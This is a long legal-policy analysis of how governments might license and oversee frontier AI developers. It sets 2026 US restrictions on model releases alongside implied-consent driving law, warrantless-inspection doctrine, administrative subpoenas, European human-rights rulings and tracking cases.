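Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

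OpenAI began the preview on 26 June, the day of the partial clearance for Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners were to receive access and that Altman told staff the government was approving them individually. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

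The delay lasted less than two weeks. Still, OpenAI had even less to challenge in court than Anthropic, because it had agreed to a request rather than received an order.

### The unpublished framework of August

On 4 August officials presented the voluntary framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), but the White House refused to publish it.

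Sources described some of the framework's contents to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. During the 30-day review, companies would keep a model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and log who used it. Such logs help catch a thief or a careless employee, but they would be a poor substitute for the logging condition because they needn't record what the model itself does.

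Developers outside the meeting had no way to learn the terms. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that these firms would not join because they knew too little about the framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The cyber tests could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them classified, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who must submit a model or how to contest a decision. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

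At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, including monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any way to enforce it.

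### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that although none of the administration's steps amounts to licensing alone, together they do, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The article warns that a president could secretly name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a model and leave out the other party's.

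Kessler's testimony gives some support to the charge. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter can't explain all of its cooperation.

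Anthropic faced a literal licensing requirement for 18 days. Other developers face something closer to an unwritten veto, because they may release a model without applying for permission but can't know what will make officials intervene. Critics of regulation dislike this too. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that unexplained export orders would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*.

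The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic has also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, so export law remained the government's most readily available way to stop another model.

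## Implied consent and what a licence holder is taken to have agreed to

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no chance to agree to anything beforehand. A company that accepted a licence, however, would know its conditions and could be said to have consented to them. Implied-consent laws similarly treat American drivers as having agreed to an alcohol test if police arrest them for drunk driving. New York passed the first such law in 1953, and every state now has one.

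### From the statute to the suspended licence

States passed implied consent laws because it is almost impossible to force someone to take a breath test. The suspect must take a deep breath and blow into a machine for several seconds. Police can hold a suspect down to take blood, but many states forbid this because it leads to fights. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), legislatures responded by making cooperation a condition of the privilege of driving.

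Georgia's law is typical. An officer with reasonable grounds to arrest a driver for being under the influence must read out a warning before any test. The warning is that Georgia has "conditioned your privilege to drive" on taking the test, that refusing means losing the licence for at least a year, and that prosecutors may use a refusal of a blood or urine test at trial. The officer then asks whether the driver will take the test. Hessick, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed on behalf of a convicted Georgia driver, point out that refusing can bring a heavier penalty than failing, since a driver who fails may not lose the licence for a year.

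"Consent" is an odd word for this, because the driver has supposedly agreed already, yet the officer asks again and the driver can say no. In practice the law penalises refusal, but more than a fifth of American drivers whom police asked to take a test in 2011 still refused.

### Suspension first, hearing afterwards

Police in Acton, Massachusetts, arrested Donald Montrym after a collision in May 1976 and asked him to take a breath test. He refused. About twenty minutes later, after talking to his lawyer, he asked to take the test, but the police turned him down. A judge dismissed the drunk-driving charge, but the state still suspended his driving licence for 90 days, because the statute required the registrar to do so once an officer had reported a refusal.

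Montrym argued that the state owed him a hearing before it suspended his licence. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority weighed the driver's interest in keeping his licence against the risk of a mistake and the public's interest in safe roads. A suspended driver could get a hearing on the day he handed in his licence. The majority thought mistakes were unlikely because the main facts were an arrest and a refusal that two officers had witnessed. It also reasoned that a hearing before suspension would give drunk drivers a reason to refuse the test and delay losing their licences.

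Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, wrote that "noncooperation with the police, not drunken driving" triggered the suspension. He saw no emergency that could excuse punishing a driver before giving him a hearing. Montrym also denied that the police had warned him of the penalty, the kind of dispute a hearing could have settled.

### Refusal as evidence

Four years later the court considered the case of a driver in Madison, South Dakota, who had refused a blood test, saying "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test." Prosecutors wanted to tell the jury about the refusal, but the state's courts excluded it, holding that South Dakota had forced him to incriminate himself.

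The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983). An earlier case had allowed states to take a suspect's blood by force. The majority reasoned that if South Dakota could do that, it did nothing worse by letting suspects refuse the test and penalising them for refusing. The Court called the right to refuse "a matter of grace" from the legislature, and said that revoking a licence for a year was "unquestionably legitimate" if the driver had proper procedural protection.

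This reasoning works only if the state is entitled to the test, and the next cases made that entitlement much less certain for blood tests.

### When police take the blood anyway

An officer in Missouri stopped Tyler McNeely for speeding just after 2 a.m. McNeely refused a breath test, so the officer drove him to a hospital and warned him that he would lose his licence for a year if he refused a blood test. He still refused, and the officer had a technician take his blood without trying to get a warrant.

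In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), Missouri argued that every drunk-driving arrest is an emergency because alcohol steadily disappears from the blood. The justices rejected this. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, police must get a warrant if they can reasonably do so without seriously undermining the test. Four of the justices added that states had other ways to secure evidence, including implied-consent laws with "significant consequences" for refusal. McNeely could lose his licence for refusing, but the implied-consent law did not cancel his refusal.

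### Birchfield and the limit on punishment

Some states had meanwhile made refusal a crime. *Birchfield v. North Dakota* combined the cases of three drivers.

| Driver | Test | Response | Consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danny Birchfield, North Dakota | Blood | Refused | Criminal conviction, with 30 days in jail, 20 of them suspended | Conviction reversed |
| William Bernard, Minnesota | Breath | Refused | Prosecution, with a minimum sentence of three years | Prosecution allowed |
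| Steve Beylund, North Dakota | Blood | Agreed, after an officer said refusal was a crime | Fine and two-year licence suspension | State court to reconsider whether he agreed voluntarily |

The court held that police may demand a breath test from anyone they lawfully arrest for drunk driving, because the test intrudes very little on privacy. They don't need the driver's consent, so a state can punish refusal as it would punish someone for obstructing a valid warrant. Police need a warrant for a blood test unless there is an emergency, because a blood test pierces the skin and leaves them with a sample they could keep and test for other things, and a breath test usually provides the evidence.

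North Dakota's fallback argument was implied consent. Justice Samuel Alito replied that there "must be a limit to the consequences" that drivers accept by using the roads, and that a criminal conviction for refusing a blood test exceeded that limit. The three drivers hadn't challenged the laws that take away a licence or let prosecutors mention a refusal, and he left those laws in place.

Hessick and colleagues object that state courts have treated this last remark as a binding ruling, no matter how harsh the civil penalty. They are right that the case didn't decide the point. But the justices have spoken approvingly of licence suspension in several cases over almost forty years, and they would have to disavow much of what they have said to forbid it.

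In *Birchfield*, Minnesota could prosecute Bernard for refusing a search because the search was lawful without his agreement. The common summary of the case, that it allows civil penalties and forbids criminal ones, is therefore inaccurate. For AI, Congress could make it a crime to defy a valid warrant for an agent's logs. It would have a much weaker legal basis for jailing an executive who refused a demand that was lawful only because the company had accepted a licence.

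### The unconscious driver

Gerald Mitchell was too drunk to take a breath test at a Wisconsin police station and had passed out by the time he reached the hospital. An officer read him the standard warning anyway, got no answer and had his blood taken. Wisconsin's law presumed that an unconscious driver had not withdrawn consent, so the state argued that he had consented to the test.

In *Mitchell v. Wisconsin* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide whether an implied-consent law could replace a warrant, but it didn't answer the question. Four justices concluded instead that an unconscious driver almost always presents an emergency, which allows a test without a warrant. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the four that earlier decisions had not rested on the idea that implied-consent laws "create actual consent to all the searches they authorize". Justice Clarence Thomas, who favoured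 a broader emergency rule, supplied the fifth vote to send the case back to Wisconsin. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues took the view that no statute can create the consent the Fourth Amendment requires, The Gazette (2024) reported.

### State courts since Birchfield

State courts have generally let legislatures penalise refusal, but have struck down laws that allow police to take blood from people who haven't agreed. Maine's highest court threw out a compulsory testing law after officers had blood taken from a lorry driver trapped in his cab (Ankney, *Maine Supreme Court Declares Blood Draw Statute Unconstitutional, Overruling Cormier*). In 2021, Wisconsin's highest court struck down the provision police had used on Mitchell (WPR, *Court Throws Out State Law Allowing Blood Draws*). Colorado's ruled in 2024 that drivers can revoke the consent the statute gives on their behalf. In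 Pennsylvania in 2025, Justice David Wecht wrote that implied-consent laws can't waive the Fourth Amendment rights of everyone who drives (Bloomberg Law).

Georgia's highest court upheld the state's penalties in March 2025. It reasoned that the law gives drivers a choice rather than an order. A Wisconsin appeals court agreed a year later. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *COA rejects facial challenge to Implied Consent Law* (2026), the judges described the statute as a choice between taking the test and facing "license revocation and other civil penalties". In April the same court rejected Layne Stenberg's claim that the law imposed an unconstitutional condition. Stenberg had refused a blood test and argued that police should have offered him a breath test. The state's supreme court had already rejected that argument, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *COA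 again holds that Wisconsin’s implied consent law is constitutional* (2026).

Kentucky's supreme court took a stricter view in 2021, holding that prosecutors may not use a driver's refusal of a warrantless blood test as evidence of guilt. That seems the better reading of the federal cases, because *Neville* assumed that the state could compel the test, and since *McNeely* and *Birchfield* the state has usually needed a warrant to do so.

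### Is it really consent?

John Locke wrote in 1689 that a person who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, even though he would drown if he left.

Defenders of implied consent can say that drivers are not in the sleeping man's position. The law is public, and an officer explains the penalty before the driver chooses. Nobody has to drive, and drunk drivers put others at risk. In the early 1980s, alcohol-related crashes killed about 25,000 Americans a year. A choice can also be voluntary even when both options are unpleasant. The *Neville* majority observed that criminal suspects often face hard choices, such as whether to testify.

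Talley (2022), in *The Fourth Amendment and the Dangerous Fiction of “Implied Consent”*, argues against implied consent on the ground that consent is a historical fact. Someone must have been willing to allow the particular search at the time, and competent to decide. A legislature can't make that true of millions of strangers in advance. Talley also objects that implied consent laws rely on the moral authority of real agreement while denying people the right to change their minds. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg raised the same concern at oral argument in *Mitchell*, asking, "it's a fiction, isn't it?"

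Implied consent is even more of a fiction when drivers can't bargain over the terms. A driver can't reject the condition on alcohol tests and keep the licence. In much of the United States, a person who gives up driving may have to give up a job as well.

Consent can still be valid when the alternative is bad. A patient who will die without an operation can validly agree to it, because the surgeon didn't cause the illness. But the state creates the driver's bad alternative by banning unlicensed driving, so its right to offer the bargain depends on whether the ban is justified. The danger to other people justifies the ban, and consent adds very little to that justification. Implied-consent laws are therefore easier to defend as safety rules with a penalty than as agreements.

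An AI regulator should draw the same conclusion. It would have to justify each monitoring condition by the danger that condition addresses, even if the company had signed the licence. In *Birchfield*, the federal government itself suggested that drivers could be taken to accept only reasonable conditions, meaning those that are connected to driving and carry proportionate penalties. Alito thought this was much the same as the Fourth Amendment test of reasonableness.

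### What refusal would cost a developer

A frontier developer looks more like a consenting party than a driver does, because it has lawyers to read the licence terms and lobbyists to seek changes to them. Anthropic, for example, circulated its own bill. A developer would also sign for its licence, which might matter to the Supreme Court. According to Law360, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested during the *Mitchell* argument that a driver who signs a form agreeing to blood tests has given "actual consent".

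A developer, however, would lose far more by refusing than a driver would. If a company just above the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold earned all its money from licensed models, a 90-day suspension like Montrym's would cost it more than $400 million, and some customers would not return. A driver can take the bus for three months, but a developer with no licensed product may not survive that long. A milder first step would be to suspend only the model whose records the company had withheld.

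*Mackey* gives some support for suspending a licence quickly when a developer refuses access, because whether a company handed over its logs by the deadline is a simple fact, like whether Montrym took the breath test. It is much harder to establish that a model is dangerous, so the case is a poor precedent for suspending a licence on that ground without a hearing. Even for a refusal, the regulator should offer a hearing within days, since prompt review was a large part of the majority's reasoning.

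The driver cases alone probably don't justify continuous monitoring, though separate cases on business inspections may. An alcohol test follows an arrest, takes a few minutes and measures one thing. A logging condition would apply every day to companies that nobody suspects of anything. Mitchell's lawyer, Andrew Hinkel, warned that a state could use the same theory to declare that driving means consenting to a GPS tracker, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript. A compulsory log of everything an agent does is closer to that tracker than to a breath test.

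The comparison with breath and blood tests fits better where an incident has already happened and the regulator wants particular records. Even then, the full text of an agent's conversations resembles a blood sample more than a breath test, because officials could keep it and search it for things unrelated to the incident. A regulator should first ask for times, permissions and tool calls if those could answer its question, and get a warrant if it needs the text.

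### Operators who never applied

Suppose only developers need a deployment licence, and a hospital runs its scheduling agent on a licensed model. The hospital has signed nothing with the government. Has it consented to an inspection of its logs?

Implied-consent laws don't depend on a licence application. When police stopped the driver in *Neville*, the state had already revoked his licence after an earlier conviction. The statute still covered him because it applied to anyone operating a vehicle in South Dakota. Congress could likewise write a law that applied to anyone running an agent on a frontier model.

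The difficulty is giving notice. A driver knows that he is driving, and an officer reads him the warning before he decides whether to take the test. A hospital may buy scheduling software without realising that the latest update added an agent, or which company's model it uses. A clause deep in the supplier's terms of service would no more inform the hospital than the officer's warning informed Mitchell, who was unconscious. The hospital would also have no say in the terms, though it could leave more easily than a developer could, because its staff could go back to booking the appointments.

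Operators should therefore have to register before they run agents that use frontier models. A one-page form could state which records the operator must keep, who may ask for them and what happens if the operator refuses. Small operators that refuse should lose permission to run such agents rather than face a fine designed for a company with billions in revenue. Registration wouldn't give a hospital more bargaining power, but it would at least mean that somebody there had read the conditions and decided to go ahead.

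### Users whose conversations are in the logs

A driver who agrees to a breath test gives a sample of his own breath, but a developer that agrees to logging hands over mostly other people's words. Its users hold no licence, and some may only have asked a chatbot about a rash. The logs also cover people who aren't users, such as a patient whose appointment was moved by a hospital's AI agent.

Implied-consent laws apply to the person operating the vehicle, so a driver's licence doesn't let police take blood from the passengers. Wecht's objection to waiving the rights of all drivers as a class applies even more strongly to users of AI systems, who haven't taken up a dangerous activity that the state could forbid.

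Accepting a chatbot's terms of service doesn't close this gap. The user makes that agreement with the company, and a later legal demand can override what the company promised. In 2025, for example, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. Unlike drivers, users also can't refuse a particular search, because they usually don't know it is happening.

A licence condition can't rely on the developer's or operator's consent to justify reading users' conversations. The licence holder can agree to keep records, to let examiners test its models and to explain its own conduct. When officials want to read what an identifiable person wrote, the statute should require them to get a warrant, as they would to search that person's filing cabinet.

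## Inspection without a warrant in closely regulated industries

Even if a developer's signature on a licence can't justify a warrantless search by itself, a regulator could argue that the nature of the business does. American courts let officials inspect a few heavily supervised trades without a warrant, partly because anyone who enters such a trade knows that inspectors will come. Frontier AI may be dangerous enough to join them, but so far it has been supervised far less closely than quarrying.

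### Why inspectors normally need a warrant

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that San Francisco housing inspectors needed a warrant to enter Roland Camara's home without his consent. An inspector on a routine visit had learned that Camara was living in part of a building where the permit didn't allow it, and the city prosecuted him for refusing to let inspectors in without a warrant. In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same rule to businesses, ruling for a warehouse owner who had turned away a fire inspector.

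These warrants are easier to get than the ones police use. Under the federal appeals court ruling in *Johnson v. Smith* (10th Cir. 2024), an inspector has to show only that reasonable standards call for an inspection, based for example on the type of building or the time since the last visit, and not that the particular building probably breaks the rules. A judge could therefore approve a visit to an AI developer simply because it was due under a published schedule.

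### Liquor, guns and mines

The exceptions began with liquor, in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). Federal agents who suspected a New York caterer of breaking the liquor tax laws had asked to see its locked storeroom, and broke the lock when the firm's president refused. The Supreme Court held that Congress could authorise liquor inspections without a warrant, because such inspections were older than the Fourth Amendment. However, the statute only let the government fine a firm for refusing entry, so the agents had no right to break in.

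The Supreme Court extended the exception to gun dealers in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). Federal gun control had a much shorter history than liquor regulation, but the justices thought inspections were crucial to preventing violent crime. They added that a dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect the records and the stock. This resembles implied consent, although the dealer's knowledge was only one of the Court's reasons.

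The government then tried to extend the exception to almost every workplace. In September 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho, that the agency had chosen through its selection process. The manager, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, and the inspector had none. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court sided with Barlow. The government had argued that asking for a warrant would give employers time to hide hazards. The justices replied that a judge can issue a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without telling the employer, so the inspector can still return unannounced.

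In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors enter mines without a warrant. The case began in July 1978, when an inspector returned to a Wisconsin quarry to check whether it had corrected 25 violations. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, refused to let the inspection continue without a warrant. The Court upheld the law because mining was among the most hazardous industries, the safety standards were detailed, and Congress required at least two inspections a year for surface mines and four for underground ones. If a mine operator refused entry, the government could go to court for an injunction.

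The quarry's operator objected that quarries had no long history of federal regulation. The justices answered that if such a history were the only test, inspectors would always need a warrant in new industries with enormous risks, such as nuclear power.

### The Burger test

In November 1982 five plainclothes police officers inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. Burger had neither the licence nor the record of vehicles and parts that New York law required. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles in the yard, checked them on a police computer and found that some were stolen. Burger argued that the search was unconstitutional but lost by six votes to three.

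The US Supreme Court in *New York v. Burger* (1987) set out the test that courts still use. The business must first belong to a closely regulated industry. Even then, an inspection without a warrant is reasonable only if it meets three criteria:

1. A substantial government interest must lie behind the regulatory scheme under which officials make the inspection.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to further that scheme.
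3. The inspection programme must be certain and regular enough to provide a "constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant". Owners must be able to learn from the statute that the search is lawful and has a properly defined scope. The statute must also limit the inspectors' discretion, with careful limits on time, place and scope.

New York's law on warrantless junkyard inspections met the constitutional test. Stolen parts move through a junkyard quickly, so inspectors needed to arrive unannounced. The law allowed them to come only during business hours and to examine only the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered.

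The inspection clause in *New York v. Burger* (1987) was only three years old when police inspected the junkyard. The Supreme Court majority still found a long history of regulation by treating car junkyards as a new branch of an old trade, since New York had been inspecting junk shops for at least 140 years. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought that a licence, a fee and a record book barely amounted to close regulation, because New York City demanded as much of bowling alleys and laundries. He called it "obvious bootstrapping" to cite the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation. New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a state AI licence there could not rely on it.

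### Patel and the right to object first

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the records on demand. The majority worried that police could use it to harass owners, who would risk arrest by refusing even a tenth search in one day.

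The majority said the Court had found only four industries closely regulated in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It found that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels needed licences and had to meet hygiene standards, but the majority reasoned, citing a brief from Google, that almost any business would qualify as closely regulated if such general rules were enough.

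Outside closely regulated industries, officials who have no warrant, consent or emergency must offer precompliance review, which lets the business take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. The reviewer can be an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within a government agency, and is needed only when a business objects.

The hotels in *Patel* had not challenged the duty to keep a guest register, and the US Supreme Court left that duty in place. The case is therefore no obstacle to a licence condition that requires developers to keep logs, but it is an obstacle when an official demands to read them on the spot.

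### How courts now decide whether a trade qualifies

Scott Johnson trains other people's bird dogs at a kennel on his family's homestead in Kansas. State law allowed inspectors to visit without a warrant or notice, and treated acceptance of a kennel licence as conclusive consent. Johnson and his wife sued. A district court dismissed the case, but in June 2024 the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claim. It listed four factors that decide whether an industry is closely regulated:

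- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry;
- how extensive and intrusive the regulation is;
- whether other jurisdictions regulate it in similar ways;
- whether the industry would threaten public welfare if nobody regulated it.

Kansas had a strong case only on the second, because it had detailed rules on housing, feeding and veterinary care. The judges found 34 states that regulated pet businesses, but only nine that allowed routine, unannounced inspections of boarding or training kennels without a warrant. In *Burger*, 38 states had comparable junkyard laws. The judges also refused to count the disputed inspection clause in the state's favour, because that would mean using the clause to justify itself.

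Whether a business counts as closely regulated depends heavily on how a court defines its industry. The Tenth Circuit looked only at boarding and training kennels, whose customers would notice if their dogs came home ill. Another appeals court treated charter boats separately from commercial fishing in a dispute over compulsory GPS trackers. But a third held that a rancher's dump truck belonged to the closely regulated trucking industry, even though he used it only for his ranch, because an overweight truck is just as dangerous whoever owns it.

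The appeals court left open whether Kansas could prove its case with better evidence. It also revived the claim that the state had imposed an unconstitutional condition by requiring Johnson to give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence. Calling the inspection consensual did not exempt the statute from the *Burger* test.

### Does frontier AI qualify?

The best argument for including frontier AI among closely regulated industries is the danger of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, or much worse ones. *Dewey*'s remark about nuclear power fits an industry this new, and the Tenth Circuit relied on it in 2024 when it said that a substantial new threat could make up for a lack of regulatory history. But danger may not be enough by itself, because most appeals courts that have considered the question since *Patel* treat it as one factor among several.

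The other factors count against the government. Frontier AI has no tradition of warrantless inspection, and the states' disclosure and reporting laws are much less intrusive than the rules for mines. Software has no long history of close inspection either, so treating AI as a new branch of software would not help the government in the way that treating car junkyards as a new branch of the junk shop trade did.

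Nuclear power is also a less helpful precedent than it appears. Private companies have needed a federal licence to run a reactor since Congress first let them own one in 1954, so no reactor owner ever had reason to expect privacy from inspectors. Frontier developers, by contrast, built their businesses without needing a licence. The case itself concerned a quarry, and the justices mentioned nuclear power only as an illustration.

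If Congress passed a licensing law, its inspection clause wouldn't count under *Johnson* as evidence that the industry is closely regulated, but its other rules might. Detailed duties on logging, security and shutdown would help to show close regulation, as the kennel rules did in Kansas, though they would carry more weight after several years than on the day the law took effect. Developers' voluntary agreements with evaluators would probably not make up for a short history of regulation. When Los Angeles argued that hotels had once left their registers open to the public, the US Supreme Court replied that this had little bearing on what officials could demand without consent.

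A court today would probably find that frontier developers are not closely regulated, but it could find otherwise after they had spent some years under a strict licence. Agent operators have a stronger argument that they are not closely regulated, because a hospital that uses an agent to book appointments poses few of the risks of training a frontier model. The dump-truck case suggests that this argument would be weaker if the hospital ran its own copy of a frontier model with access to powerful tools.

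### An unannounced visit under the three criteria

A licensing law might let a government examiner arrive without notice, read the logs and test any model in use. Even if a court accepted that frontier developers were closely regulated, the visit would have to pass all three parts of the *Burger* test.

The first requirement should be easy to meet. The Tenth Circuit requires a reason to think that supervising this particular industry will reduce the harm, and the Hugging Face break-in provides one because it began inside a developer's own evaluations.

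The government would find it hardest to show that warrantless inspections are necessary. Staff at an AI company could delete a saved version of a model or tighten an agent's permissions in minutes, so some evidence could disappear as fast as stolen car parts, but a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. Los Angeles, with about 2,000 hotels, failed to persuade the US Supreme Court that warrants and subpoenas would be unworkable, and a regulator overseeing a handful of frontier developers would have a much weaker argument. The government would also need evidence that warrantless inspections are necessary in practice. In a case about precious-metal dealers, an appeals court found warrantless inspections of all their records unnecessary after the state's chief examiner testified that only one dealer in three years had refused to show them.

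A good logging condition makes it even harder for the government to show that it needs to inspect without a warrant. If the developer regularly sends fingerprints of its logs to an outsider, it can't rewrite the logs unnoticed while a judge considers a warrant. Surprise inspections would then matter mainly for checking things the logs miss, such as whether anyone is watching the alerts.

Whether a law meets the third criterion depends on how it is drafted. Kansas inspectors return every 15 to 24 months if a kennel has passed its last three inspections, and within a year if it failed either of the last two. An AI law could use a similar schedule with shorter intervals, add a visit after each serious incident, and list the records and systems that examiners may see. The FRONTIER Act's right to "timely access upon request" comes with no such schedule, so it would be a poor basis for surprise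 visits. A resident examiner's presence is predictable, but the law would need especially clear limits on what an examiner who is always in the building may inspect.

Using private verifiers wouldn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

### Subpoenas with a chance to object

A regulator could avoid most of this dispute by using an administrative subpoena, a written demand that an agency can issue without a judge's approval or evidence of a violation. A 2002 Justice Department report, which the US Supreme Court cited in *Patel*, counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas.

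If the regulator wants a week of logs from one agent, it sends the developer a subpoena naming the agent, the dates and the reason. Most developers would comply. A developer that thinks the demand is too broad asks an administrative law judge to quash it, and pays no penalty while the judge decides. *Patel* allows police who suspect tampering to guard a hotel register until the hearing. The AI equivalent would be a sealed copy of the logs that neither side could open. If the developer loses and still refuses, the regulator can fine it or suspend its licence.

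An AI regulator should therefore not punish a refusal until a reviewer has confirmed that the regulator was entitled to the records, even if that takes a few days. Massachusetts acted faster in *Mackey v. Montrym*, but there the state was entitled to ask for the breath test.

Subpoenas traditionally cover documents and testimony, so the law should expressly allow the regulator to demand a test of a model in the same way. The law should also provide for warrants for visits where surprise matters.

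| | Subpoena | Ex parte warrant | Visit with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The regulator | A judge | The regulator |
| Can the company object first? | Yes, before any penalty | No | Not necessarily |
| Does it preserve surprise? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best use for AI | Logs, documents and planned tests | Suspected concealment | Emergencies |

With the first two available, the government would rarely need to argue that AI is closely regulated. A subpoena for a week's logs is also much easier to defend than a permanent feed of everything an agent does.

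### Business premises under European human rights law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's home and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights extends this protection to business premises. The Convention binds the UK and every EU member state. The court asks whether the law limits officials' discretion and protects the business against abuse, and it has no fixed list of closely regulated industries. In 1993 it ruled against France in three customs cases because the conditions on searches were too lax.

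A judge's warrant helps the state justify an inspection, but an inspection without one can still be lawful. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a tax authority's demand for a copy of a server that several companies shared. The companies could complain and go to court, and the authority had to keep the copy sealed in the meantime. The case is a useful precedent for AI logs, which also mix one company's records with other people's.

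Italy's tax inspections had far weaker safeguards. Twelve companies and a sole trader complained after officials entered their premises between 2018 and 2022 and examined or copied their records, in one case on eighteen dates. The local head of the tax authority or the revenue police had authorised the visits. Some authorisations gave no reason beyond the revenue police's own initiative, and Italy's highest court had held that they did not have to give one.

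In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8. It accepted that tax officials need fairly wide powers early in an investigation, because their checks complement the taxpayer's duty to supply accurate information. But Italian law left officials free to decide whom to inspect and what to take, and offered no effective review afterwards. A business could generally challenge an inspection only once a tax assessment followed, which might take years or never happen.

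The judgment requires Italy to change its law so that:

- the rules specify when and on what conditions officials may inspect;
- officials give reasons that meet those conditions;
- safeguards prevent indiscriminate access, or at least stop officials keeping and using unrelated material;
- the business learns, by the start of the inspection, the reasons, the scope, its right to professional help and the consequences of refusing;
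- a business that thinks the inspectors are breaking the law can get a quick, binding interim ruling before the inspection ends.

Italy has struggled to comply with the *Italgomme* judgment. Rovagnati (2025), in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU*, argues that a provision in a 2025 decree did not properly align the law with it. In December 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found the same violation in eight more applications, according to Law and Pluralism's summary of *Agrisud 2014 s.r.l. semplificata and Others v. Italy* (2025).

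A British licence for frontier models would have to meet these standards. The regulator might claim the same latitude as tax officials, since a licensed developer would also have a duty to report accurately on itself. The Strasbourg cases are more lenient than *Patel* about timing, because review can come after the inspection has begun, but stricter about how the material is kept and used. If an examiner copied a developer's logs to investigate one agent, rules would have to prevent the examiner from keeping the thousands of unrelated conversations in those logs or using them for another purpose.

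## Court cases on continuous tracking and bulk records

Rules designed for temporary visits, such as a tax inspection, don't obviously fit a licence condition that would send a developer's logs to the regulator every day. American courts have faced this problem with GPS trackers on fishing boats and with companies that must regularly send the government copies of their records, and have disagreed about the answer.

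### What tracking reveals over time

In 2005 police in Washington, D.C., suspected a nightclub owner named Antoine Jones of dealing drugs. After their warrant had expired, they attached a GPS tracker to the car he drove and recorded its movements for 28 days. Officers could lawfully have followed the car on any of those days. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court nevertheless agreed that the police had conducted a search. The majority's reason was that officers had physically intruded on private property to get information. Five justices thought that long-term tracking could invade privacy even if nobody touched the car. A month of trips can reveal much more than a single trip, such as an illness, a religion or an affair.

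The next case, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), concerned phone company records rather than a tracking device. The FBI, investigating a series of robberies, had obtained records that placed Timothy Carpenter's mobile at 12,898 points over 127 days. Courts had generally held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. The US Supreme Court declined by five votes to four to extend that rule to these records, reasoning that almost everyone carries a phone and that it reports its location without the owner doing anything. Police therefore generally need a warrant for such records.

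Both cases arose from criminal investigations, and neither involved a licence. But an agent's log builds up like Carpenter's phone records. One entry might show a clinic booking, while six months of entries could reveal the patient's diagnosis, debts and divorce. *Carpenter* also protected the customer rather than the phone company. The exception for closely regulated industries depends on the business owner's reduced expectation of privacy, so even if it covered a developer, the developer's users could still claim rights of their own.

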